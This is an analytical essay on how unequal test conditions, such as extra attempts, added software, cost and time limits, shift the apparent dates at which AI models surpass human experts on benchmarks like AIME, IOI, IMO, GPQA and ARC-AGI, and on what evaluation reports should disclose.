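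New exams can include problems that closely resemble ones already online. This was true of eight of the 30 AIME problems from 2025, although these were mostly easy and made little difference to the results.

Settings fixed in advance may not suit the model. MathArena runs each model with the developer's recommended settings and no further tuning, which prevents testers from trying many versions and reporting the best. But if the format is a poor choice, its effect on the score goes uncorrected, as may have happened with Grok 4. Testers can avoid both selective reporting and a poorly chosen format by adjusting the set-up on old problems and then freezing it before the new ones appear.

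A tester who spends a week improving the instructions for a model should also test the human instructions, offer people practice and pay them enough to make an effort worthwhile. Lampinen's comparison comes close to this standard because the human training served as a guide to how much help was reasonable, and the models received less. The university contest meets it less fully because the pipeline checked its work in repeated rounds with no fixed exam session, while the students had to find their own mistakes before time ran out. The pipeline's third place is good evidence that the model had been held back, but weaker evidence that it would beat all but two of the students under equal conditions.

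## By how many months do unequal conditions shift a crossing?

The effects measured so far are hard to compare because a point on a mathematics exam has little in common with a point on a set of visual puzzles. Converting the effects to months gives them a common unit. If a model passed the experts in September with a thousand tries per question, and no model did so with one try until the following April, the extra tries made the crossing look seven months earlier.

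The mark is the human score that counts as passing. The shift is the number of months from when a published AI score first passed the mark under any conditions to when one first passed it under matched or nearly matched conditions. Sometimes the usual test puts models at a disadvantage, so they pass the mark later than they would have on a fairer test, and the shift is negative.

When no matched score exists, a rough conversion has to do:

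shift ≈ g / r,

where g is the number of points the looser condition added and r is the number of points a month that the best models were gaining on the same benchmark.

Majority voting on the AIME added 8.9 points to o1's single-answer score of 74.4%. In April 2025, o3-mini had the top score in tests by Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, with 86.5% over eight runs on each of the 2024 and 2025 exams. OpenAI had released o3-mini on 31 January, 4.6 months after publishing o1's score, so single-answer scores had risen by about 2.6 points a month. At that rate, a gain as large as the one from voting would take 3.4 months.

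The conversion assumes that scores rise steadily and that the looser condition would add as many points to newer models. The second assumption is doubtful here, since the vote had added 12 points to o1-preview. The method also fails when scores stop rising. In the Microsoft studies, textbooks and web search added 14 points to the doctors' score, but the AI's score on the journal's cases barely changed between 2025 and 2026, so there is almost no monthly gain to divide by.

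### Eight crossings, each dated twice

| Benchmark and mark | Crossing on the record | Crossing under matched or nearly matched conditions | Shift in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, recruited experts' 69.7% | 12 September 2024: o1-preview and o1, one answer per question | The same day | 0 |
| AIME, 13.9 of 15 | 12 September 2024: o1, best-ranked of 1,000 answers | 16 April 2025: o4-mini, one answer, on the 2025 exams | 7 |
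| IOI, gold | 12 September 2024: o1-ioi, 10,000 submissions per task | February 2025: o3, 50 submissions, past tasks | 5 |
| | | By 3 August 2025: OpenAI's live entry | 11 |
| IMO, silver or better | July 2024: up to three days per problem | July 2025: within the exam sessions | 12 |
| ARC-AGI-1, the o3 preview's 87.5% | 20 December 2024: $4,560 per task | 11 December 2025: GPT-5.2 Pro, $11.65 per task | 12 |
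| ARC-AGI-1, average crowd worker's 64% | 20 December 2024: o3 preview, $26 per task | July 2025: Grok 4, about $1 per task | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2, average participant's 60% | February 2026: models without added software | December 2025: GPT-5.2 inside Poetiq's software | −2 |
| GPQA Diamond, same mark, judged by an outside test | December 2024: leading models at about 75% | 12 September 2024: o1-preview in OpenAI's test | −3 |

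The zero-month shift for GPQA accounts only for the number of attempts, because OpenAI did not publish the conditions its experts worked under. o1-preview beat them by only 3.6 points on 198 questions, a margin that chance could produce. o1's margin of 7.6 points is less likely to be due to chance. That same day, OpenAI also called o1 the first model competitive with human experts on MMMU, a benchmark of questions with images. o1's MMMU score of 78.2% also came from one answer per question.

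On the AIME, o4-mini scored 92.7%, or 13.9 questions out of 15, the same average that o1 had reached with 1,000 answers per question. But the two models were tested on different years' exams. Balunovic and colleagues found that most models did suspiciously well on the 2024 questions, so o4-mini probably had the stricter test, and seven months may overstate the shift. The o3 preview of December 2024 may also have reached this level on single answers before o4-mini did, in which case the shift would be about three months.

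The five-month IOI figure ends when a model could have won gold with 50 submissions per task, according to its developer's own test on past problems. The eleven-month figure ends when a system did so in the contest itself, held in Bolivia from 27 July to 3 August (von Düring, *IOI 2025*). The olympiad happens once a year, so a system that was ready in February had to wait until the summer to compete. Five months is therefore the better estimate of the effect of the submission limit, though o3 still had 1,024 programs per task to choose from.

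The IMO's calendar has the same effect. The 2025 models reached gold, and Scientific American counted only 26 students with higher scores. The twelve months therefore cover a rise from silver to gold as well as the drop in solving time from days to hours. A model good enough for silver under exam conditions may have existed months before July 2025. The 2025 problems were also unusually easy apart from the last one, and that could have made the second date earlier.

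For ARC-AGI-1, the unequal condition is cost. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro cost $11.65 per task, which is less than the human panel's $17 but more than the $5 that ARC Prize once estimated for a person. Using the $5 threshold makes little difference to the crossing date, because the ordinary GPT-5.2 was released the same day and scored 86.2%, about a point below the o3 preview. It probably cost well under $5 per task on ARC-AGI-1, since it cost $1.90 per task on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

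The 87.5% mark is an AI score, not a human one, so this row measures how long a costly result took to become affordable. The crowd workers' average is a better test of a crossing, and against that average the shift falls to seven months. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* gives Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, about 68% at roughly $1 per task, and GPT-5 65.7% at $0.51. The models' narrow margins over the workers aren't conclusive, because the workers were tested on the public puzzles and the models on the unpublished ones.

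### Crossings that looked late

On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on its own in December 2025, below the commonly quoted human average of 60%. With Poetiq's software, the same model scored 75% that month. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that collected scores from several sources, lists models that passed 60% without such software from February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 at 69–75% and Gemini 3 Deep Think at 84.6%. The crossing therefore came two months later if only models without added software are counted than if Poetiq's result is included.

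This is weaker evidence than the IOI rows. Poetiq's 75% came from the public tasks and the 52.9% from the tasks that decide the leaderboard, so the difference in tasks may explain some of the 22-point gap. It's also debatable whether the extra software brings the model closer to a person's conditions. The software makes the model check an idea against the examples and try another, roughly as a person can, but a person doesn't get dozens of paid calls to a language model.

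The other late crossing concerns GPQA. Epoch AI lists o1-preview at 50% on GPQA Diamond, 23 points below OpenAI's figure and lower even than the smaller o1-mini, at 60%. Its list therefore shows no crossing in September 2024. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that by December leading models solved about 75% of the questions, above the 69.7% scored by the experts OpenAI recruited.

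The cause of the low score is unknown, but there is a similar case. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% (±3 points) over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in evaluation settings and complained that testers often don't report the prompt or the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

It can be unclear whether unequal conditions made a crossing look too early or too late. In January 2025, OpenAI reported a score of 32% for o3-mini on FrontierMath, just inside Epoch AI's guess of 30–50% for human teams. OpenAI's December 2025 table lists 31.0% for the much stronger GPT-5.1, released in November, more than nine months after the first result. Either the first test's conditions were fair and later tests made the crossing look nine months late, or they were too generous and made it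 look nine months early. OpenAI hasn't described o3-mini's set-up in enough detail to tell which.

### How much depends on the mark

The size of the shift depends on the human threshold, and some thresholds remove it. OpenAI said that a score of 13.9 questions on the AIME would place among the country's top 500 students, but did not give the lowest score that would qualify. If 11 questions were enough, o1 had already crossed the threshold with single answers, and the shift is zero. If the threshold was 12.5, which o1 reached by majority vote, the crossing under matched conditions came with o3-mini's 86.5%, and the shift is just under five months. The published scores support a shift of at most seven months.

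At the IMO, the shift depends even more on the threshold chosen. The 2024 systems finished one point short of gold, so there was no gold-level score under loose time limits. The first gold-level score came in July 2025, within the exam's time limit. Counting only the difference in time limits, the shift is therefore twelve months for silver and zero for gold.

GPQA has several expert scores that could serve as the human baseline. o1-preview's single answers passed both the 65% scored by the original study's experts and the 69.7% scored by OpenAI's recruits. o1-preview did not pass the 74% that experts score when their recognised mistakes are discounted, but o1 did. Neither model reached the 81.3% that LabIndex, a catalogue of benchmarks, gives for experts on the Diamond questions, a figure raised by how those questions were selected. Leading models rose from about 75% in December 2024 to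 the 87% that Epoch AI lists for Grok 4 in July 2025, or 1.8 points a month. At a steady rate, they would have passed 81.3% around the beginning of April 2025, nearly seven months after the crossing that OpenAI announced.

The late crossing on ARC-AGI-2 disappears if the human mark is slightly lower. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues from ARC Prize's own technical paper that the human score should be about 53% instead of the 100% on the leaderboard. GPT-5.2 scored 0.1 points below that, and GPT-5.2 Pro passed it on release day with 54.2%, so under this mark Poetiq's software made no difference to the crossing date.

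Grading rules can also determine whether a model has crossed the expert level. On GDPval, expert judges compare a model's work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. OpenAI called GPT-5.2 its first model at or above expert level because it won or tied 70.9% of these comparisons. Splitting the ties evenly gives it about 60%, which is still a crossing. If every tie counts for the professionals, GPT-5.2 falls short with 49.8%, but the crossing date stays the same because GPT-5.2 Pro won 60.0% outright.

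### Gaps between releases

A crossing can only occur on a day when someone publishes a score. The best models may have been improving steadily in the laboratory, but published scores rise in steps, so a threshold just above one model's score cannot be crossed until the next model's score is published.

The IOI shows how misleading it can be to compare only the dates of results. With 50 submissions, o1-ioi missed bronze by four points in September 2024, and OpenAI's next result under that limit was o3's, in February 2025. Going by those dates, allowing 10,000 submissions appears to bring both bronze and gold forward by five months, even though o1-ioi was 147 points short of gold with 50 submissions. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) handles a similar problem in one of its analyses by drawing a straight line between successive record scores. A line from o1-ioi's 213 points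 to o3's 395.64 passes bronze after about three days and gold after four months.

Epoch AI's records also show how long these waits usually are. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale of general ability. GPT-4 led the index for about a year from March 2023, and o1 led for a little over three months from its full release in December 2024. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and a model has typically kept it for about seven weeks. Either date in the table could therefore be weeks late, or more than three months late in the winter of 2024–25. If both dates are late, the errors partly cancel, but the release schedule alone could still produce a shift of two or three months.

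Announcements and releases don't coincide either. OpenAI published o1's scores in September 2024 but did not release the full model until December. Counted from then, the AIME shift is four months instead of seven. (The version that ranked 1,000 answers never went on sale at all.)

Test noise sets another limit. Epoch AI puts the standard error of its GPQA scores at around 2–3 points even after repeated runs, equivalent to five to seven weeks of progress at 1.8 points a month.

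### Choosing a monthly rate

The conversion from points to months is most fragile around September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Majority voting added 5 points to o1-preview's GPQA score, and the value of those points in months depends on the period used for the rate:

| Period | Change in GPQA Diamond score | Points per month | Value of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to August 2024 | Claude 2's 35% to GPT-4o's 49% | 1.1 | 4.6 months |
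| August 2024 to July 2025 | GPT-4o's 49% to Grok 4's 87% | 3.4 | 1.5 months |
| December 2024 to July 2025 | About 75% to Grok 4's 87% | 1.8 | 2.8 months |

The middle row includes a single jump that no steady rate describes. Epoch AI found the same pattern in three of its four measures of ability. Two separate straight lines predicted later results best, with reasoning models starting higher and then improving two to three times as fast. Epoch AI estimates that the record on the Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for other models. The two lines were nearly 5 points apart when reasoning models arrived, which is about nine months of progress at the older pace.

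The safest rate to use is one from the same side of the jump as the score. For o1-preview's vote, that rate is 1.8 points a month, which gives a shift of nearly three months. The AIME rate of 2.6 points a month also comes from after the jump. o1's reranked score was 18 points above its single-answer score, which converts to seven months at that rate and matches the interval between the actual dates.

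### What the shifts do to the curve

Suppose that scores under matched conditions rise by r points a month. If a looser condition adds g points to every score, the whole curve moves g/r months earlier and keeps its slope. The slope changes when only one score gets the extra points. Measured from a strict score m months before it, progress then appears to run at

r + g/m

points a month, and towards a strict score m months after it, at only r − g/m. The curve looks too steep up to the crossing and too flat afterwards.

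The IOI results follow this pattern. Under the 50-submission limit, OpenAI's systems gained 183 points in five months, passing the bronze, silver and gold thresholds. If the 10,000-submission score is included, OpenAI goes from below bronze to gold on a single day and then gains only 33 points in the next five months. The model was improving throughout, but a reader who saw only the second curve might conclude that it had jumped past the students and then stalled.

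The results on ARC-AGI-1 are similar. At December 2024 prices, the o3 preview passed both the crowd average of 64% and ARC Prize's 85% threshold on the same day. At costs near a person's, AI systems passed the crowd average in July 2025 and the 85% threshold five months later, in December. In between, GPT-5.1 scored 72.8%.

Testing early models under weak conditions also makes the curve look steeper, but it makes the crossing appear later. Epoch AI's list has o1-preview at 50% and leading models at about 75% three months later, an apparent gain of 25 points. Using OpenAI's figure of 73.3% for o1-preview, the gain is less than 2 points. Whether the crossing shifts earlier or later, the false steepness comes from conditions changing partway through the record.

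Some gains between models remain large when both get the same number of attempts. On the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of problems with one answer each, and o1 solved 93% with 1,000 answers and reranking. The gap shrinks to about 65 points when o1 also gives one answer. On GPQA, where unequal conditions don't shift the crossing, single-answer accuracy rose from 50.6% to 77.3% between the same two models.

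Part of even that rise may come from a looser condition, because a single answer from o1 includes far more reasoning than one from GPT-4o. Epoch AI lists greater test-time compute among several changes that arrived with reasoning models, and its data can't separate their effects. Progress didn't speed up at all on its fourth measure, WeirdML, where every model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. That is consistent with looser conditions contributing to the rise, but Epoch AI offers two other explanations, that developers hadn't trained their models for such a restricted setting and that there were too few early results to detect a change.

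Under roughly equal conditions, AI systems went from the lower to the upper mark in about four months at the IOI, five on ARC-AGI-1 and nearly seven on GPQA. The ranges between the marks differ in width, and each estimate rests on only a few scores. All three periods were still much shorter than the three years AI Impacts found for image recognition, or the more than thirty for Go.

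## Which conditions should be equal?

When an unequal condition shifts the date at which AI overtakes experts on a benchmark by several months, the shift matters only if that condition should have been equal. People who compare AI with experts disagree about which conditions should be. Some would hold both sides to the rules of the exam, while others would let an AI do whatever it can do in practice.

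### Seven changes to an exam

The mathematician Terence Tao argued for strict rules in July 2025, after the AI companies announced their results on that year's IMO. He objected to treating AI ability as a single quantity, because it varies by orders of magnitude with the resources and help a tool gets and with how people report the results. He imagined a national team of six students whose leader changes the exam's format. All but one of the changes he described have counterparts in published AI results.

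| Change to the students' exam | Counterpart in AI results |
|---|---|
| Several days for each problem | DeepMind's systems took up to three days in 2024 |
| The leader rewrites the problems in a handier form | People translated the 2024 problems into a formal language |
| Calculators, textbooks or the internet | Code and web search on other exams |
| The six work on a problem together and share their progress | Gemini explored and combined several solutions in 2025 |
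| The leader suggests promising approaches | Huang and Yang first told Gemini to try induction on Problem 1 |
| All six write a solution and the leader submits the best | Gemini 2.5 Pro chose among 32 of its own proofs |
| The team withdraws unnoticed if it has no good solution | Unknown, since a silent withdrawal leaves no record |

The students would still write every solution themselves, even if such changes carried them from below bronze to gold.

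The last change can mislead the public even if every announced result is accurate. Suppose ten companies try the exam each year, and each independently has a 20% chance of gold. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If only the winners announce their results, the public will hear of a gold medal in most years, even though each system fails 80% of the time.

A company can disclose the other six changes after the contest, but readers can rule out silent withdrawals only if the entrants register beforehand. This is a good reason for Tao's rule of not commenting on any self-reported result whose method the company had not disclosed before the competition.

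*IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by a volunteer grader at the contest, calls for an arbiter outside the AI companies to set and publish the conditions. The grader recalls that employees of one company brought laptops to the dinner after the closing ceremony and asked graders to mark their model's solutions on the spot. The post argues that consulting a few graders in this way does not make a result "officially graded".

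The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google DeepMind's 35 points but not the computing used to earn them. Official graders can check that a proof is correct without knowing how many others the system wrote and discarded.

### Do the details matter?

Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, raised the problem of discarded solutions in Scientific American. She compared a model that writes several solutions and submits the one it rates highest to several students who work separately, then meet and hand in only their best paper. Riehl expected students to score higher under this rule too. The FrontierMath contest gives a rough idea of the possible gain, since pooling the eight teams' results nearly doubled the human score. Students who had to agree on one paper would gain less because they would sometimes pick the wrong one.

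One reply is that these objections are valid but matter only within a narrow band of ability. Most secondary-school students would score zero at the IMO even with extra days, teammates and a choice among several solutions. A model that scores 35 without tools or the internet therefore has a rare ability, regardless of the other test conditions. On this view, running many copies in parallel is also fair, because AI can do it in real work, much as a person uses many neurons at once.

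The reply is right about most students, but experts' scores fall within a narrow range, and systems overtake experts within that range. At the 2024 informatics olympiad, a higher submission limit raised o1-ioi's result from no medal to gold. Most people would presumably have scored close to zero under either limit, so the limit hardly affects the conclusion that the system could program better than most people, but it does determine whether the system had caught up with the gold medallists.

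The comparison with neurons is less convincing, because a student can't add neurons for an exam, while a developer can rent more processors. Parallel copies are an advantage at work, but an employer who can run a hundred copies of a model can also hire more than one person, so it is more useful there to compare what each option costs.

Identical rules can also be unfair. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that a test should suit each kind of mind. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a mind is capable of, from performance, what it manages under particular conditions. To compare competence, Firestone suggested giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each. The cap on AlphaStar's clicks gave a machine a human limit. Lampinen's example sentences adapted a grammar task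 to language models.

To apply an exam rule to a model, evaluators must decide what the rule is for. For example, "pen and paper only" has no literal meaning for a language model. If the rule is meant to test reasoning without mechanical help, the model should not run code. It may still need room to write out its reasoning, because that is its equivalent of scratch paper.

### Contests, costs and limits

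To find out who would win a contest, both sides should follow the contest's rules. A company deciding whether to use a model for paid work needs to know the cost of a finished result, including failed attempts and the work of checking them. If each attempt costs c, checking it costs v, and a share p of attempts succeed, the average cost of an accepted result is

(c + v) / p.

Suppose a model costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time, while an expert costs $90 and succeeds 90% of the time. If a reviewer charges $10 to check each attempt, an accepted result costs an average of $120 from the model and $111 from the expert. If a program can check the work for free, the averages fall to $20 and $100. The model's low success rate matters much less when checking is free. In that case, the model and the expert don't need to have the same number of attempts, but the price must include all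 of them.

For some purposes, only the best result matters. A mathematical proof, for example, is equally valid however many attempts it took. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem.

The same reasoning applies to tests of dangerous abilities. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, notes that a model's highest score may deserve extra weight because a single dangerous answer could do serious harm, and it favours testing with the best available prompts and tools. Limiting the model to one attempt because the human experts had only one would be fair to the experts but could hide the danger.

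### Counting moves in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, is meant to measure people and AI on one scale by counting their moves. It has 135 small games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to work out the rules and the goal. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), lists data, time, computing and risk as resources that a test could measure, and uses the number of actions to stand for all of them. The count includes only moves that affect the game, so it leaves out reasoning and tool calls between moves.

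For each level that the AI completes, its score is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²),

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the number taken by a reference person. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Without the square, twice as many actions would earn 50%, which the designers considered too generous. The cap of 1.15 limits the effect of a lucky shortcut. (The report's equation applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 1.32, but its text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 1.15 as the maximum.)

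The score for a game is a weighted average over its levels, where the first level has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2 and so on. An AI that completes only four levels of a five-level game can get at most 10/15, or 67%, however few moves it makes. The total score is the average over all games.

ARC Prize stops an AI once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. ARC Prize considers the effect negligible, since completing the level that slowly would earn at most 4%. But a stopped AI also loses its chance at the later levels, which have more weight, so it could lose more in some games.

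*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains how ARC Prize chose the reference person. ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco, paying each about $130 for a 90-minute session plus $5 per game solved. They had one attempt at each game and the same information as the AI. At first, the reference person was the second-best player. ARC Prize later switched to the median player on each level, because on at least one level an unlucky early choice had put the shortest route out of reach. The switch and a higher cap together raised scores by about half a point.

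### What the human 100% means

At launch, ARC Prize reported that people could solve 100% of the games and that the best AI models scored below 1%. Critics objected that these figures measured different things. The 100% meant that at least two people had completed each game, while the AI's score depended on how its moves compared with those of the second-best player. The Decoder also cautioned that people and machines were not scored on the same scale.

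ARC Prize's records show that an ordinary participant would have scored well below 100%. People completed the whole game in 145 (42%) of 342 recorded attempts at the 25 public games. The private games used for official scores are harder.

The median also excludes people who didn't complete the level, so on hard levels an AI that matches the "median human" is matching one of the best players in the group. Only two of the twelve people who tried the game sp80 finished it, so the slower of those two sets the standard for its last level. All ten people who tried the public game r11l finished it, so its reference players are ordinary participants.

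### One model, two scores

The set-up caused a longer dispute. ARC Prize gave every model the same minimal set-up in its official test because it wanted to measure the model's general ability, not the skill of engineers who build software for these games. It had evidence that special software could distort the results. With software that researchers had developed on three other games, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game but stayed at 0% on another.

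In July 2026 OpenAI objected that the official set-up held its models back. Two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning between moves, and the other condensed long conversations to fit its context window. With both settings, Sol solved all six levels of a public game on which no leading model had got past the first level under the official set-up.

ARC Prize then tested OpenAI's next model both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% at a cost of $26,098 with the standard set-up, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With the set-up that preserves its reasoning, the score was 99.9% and the cost $18,817. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the second set-up even with its reasoning effort set to none. ("Harness"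 is another word for the software around a model.)

The 99.9% score seems to come from conditions closer to those people play under. A person playing a game remembers earlier thoughts without writing them down. Under the standard set-up, Astra was more like someone who forgets everything between moves except what is in a notebook. The standard set-up therefore probably makes Astra's score too low relative to people's, even though both received the same instructions.

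A comparison between models should use the same set-up for both, whichever set-up that is. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave only the 99.9%, and news reports compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard set-up. Astra scores 62.7% with the standard set-up. That is still an enormous improvement over Sol, but the 92-point gap in the news reports also includes the effect of the software.

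Neither score accounts for price. Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, but it was expensive compared with the participants. The official test has 55 games, so the 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, more than twice what ARC Prize paid a person for a whole session.

Extra attempts can also affect ARC-AGI-3 scores. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the public games. They then ran the newer Claude Fable 5 on every game where Opus 4.8 scored below 80, and kept the higher of the two scores. The human participants had one attempt per game. Because Zeng and colleagues stated this rule, readers can see that the 99% isn't a single-attempt score.

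The dispute over set-ups still mattered in December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with the set-up that preserves its reasoning.

### What developers' reports leave out

Readers can judge whether conditions were equal only if researchers report them. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines and used it to review 115 published baselines. They concluded that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably. Kang and colleagues found similar gaps in their audit of image benchmarks.

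*STREAM (ChemBio)* covers both sides of the comparison. Its 28 criteria ask a developer, among other things, to:

- describe how it prompted the model, how many answers it sampled and how it selected among them;
- list the tools and software the model had, and the limits on its time or tokens;
- give the number of runs and the uncertainty in the score;
- explain who the human participants were, how it recruited them and how it got them to do their best.

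Developers must include all this in their own reports, even if the benchmark's original paper already gives the human score. They may withhold dangerous details if an independent organisation has seen them and vouches for the test. The standard covers only the reporting, so a badly designed comparison can still get full marks if the developer describes it honestly.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to three reports published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available. Up to 23 of the standard's 28 criteria can apply to a single test, since some are alternatives to each other.

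| Report | Criteria at least partly met on its best-documented test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Seven of the criteria were not even partly met by any report. One was a sufficiently detailed account of prompts, sampling, tools and computing, the information readers most need to judge whether the AI had extra help.

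The Gemini report gave no human expert scores for its chemistry and biology tests. When Reed and colleagues added scores from other sources, Gemini was above the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. But the conditions on a virology test favoured the AI, because the experts had to identify every correct option while Gemini had to pick only one. Reed and colleagues mention this difference in a note to their chart.

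The choice of version also affected the comparison between OpenAI's models. On the easier version of the virology test, o1 and o3 both scored 59%, so o3 appeared no better than o1. On the harder version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

### Facts to look for beside a claim

Anyone who reads that an AI has beaten experts should be able to find the following:

- who the experts were, how many took the test, and whether their score is an average, a best result or a pooled one
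- how long the experts had, what they could consult, how many attempts they got and what they were paid
- which version of the model the developer tested, and whether it is the one on sale
- how many answers the model produced for each problem, and who or what chose the one that counted
- the tools, hints and software around the model, and whether any rival model had the same
- the time, tokens or money spent on each problem, including failed attempts
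- who marked the answers, and whether both sides faced the same questions in the same format
- whether the developer fixed these conditions before seeing the results, and how many other runs it made
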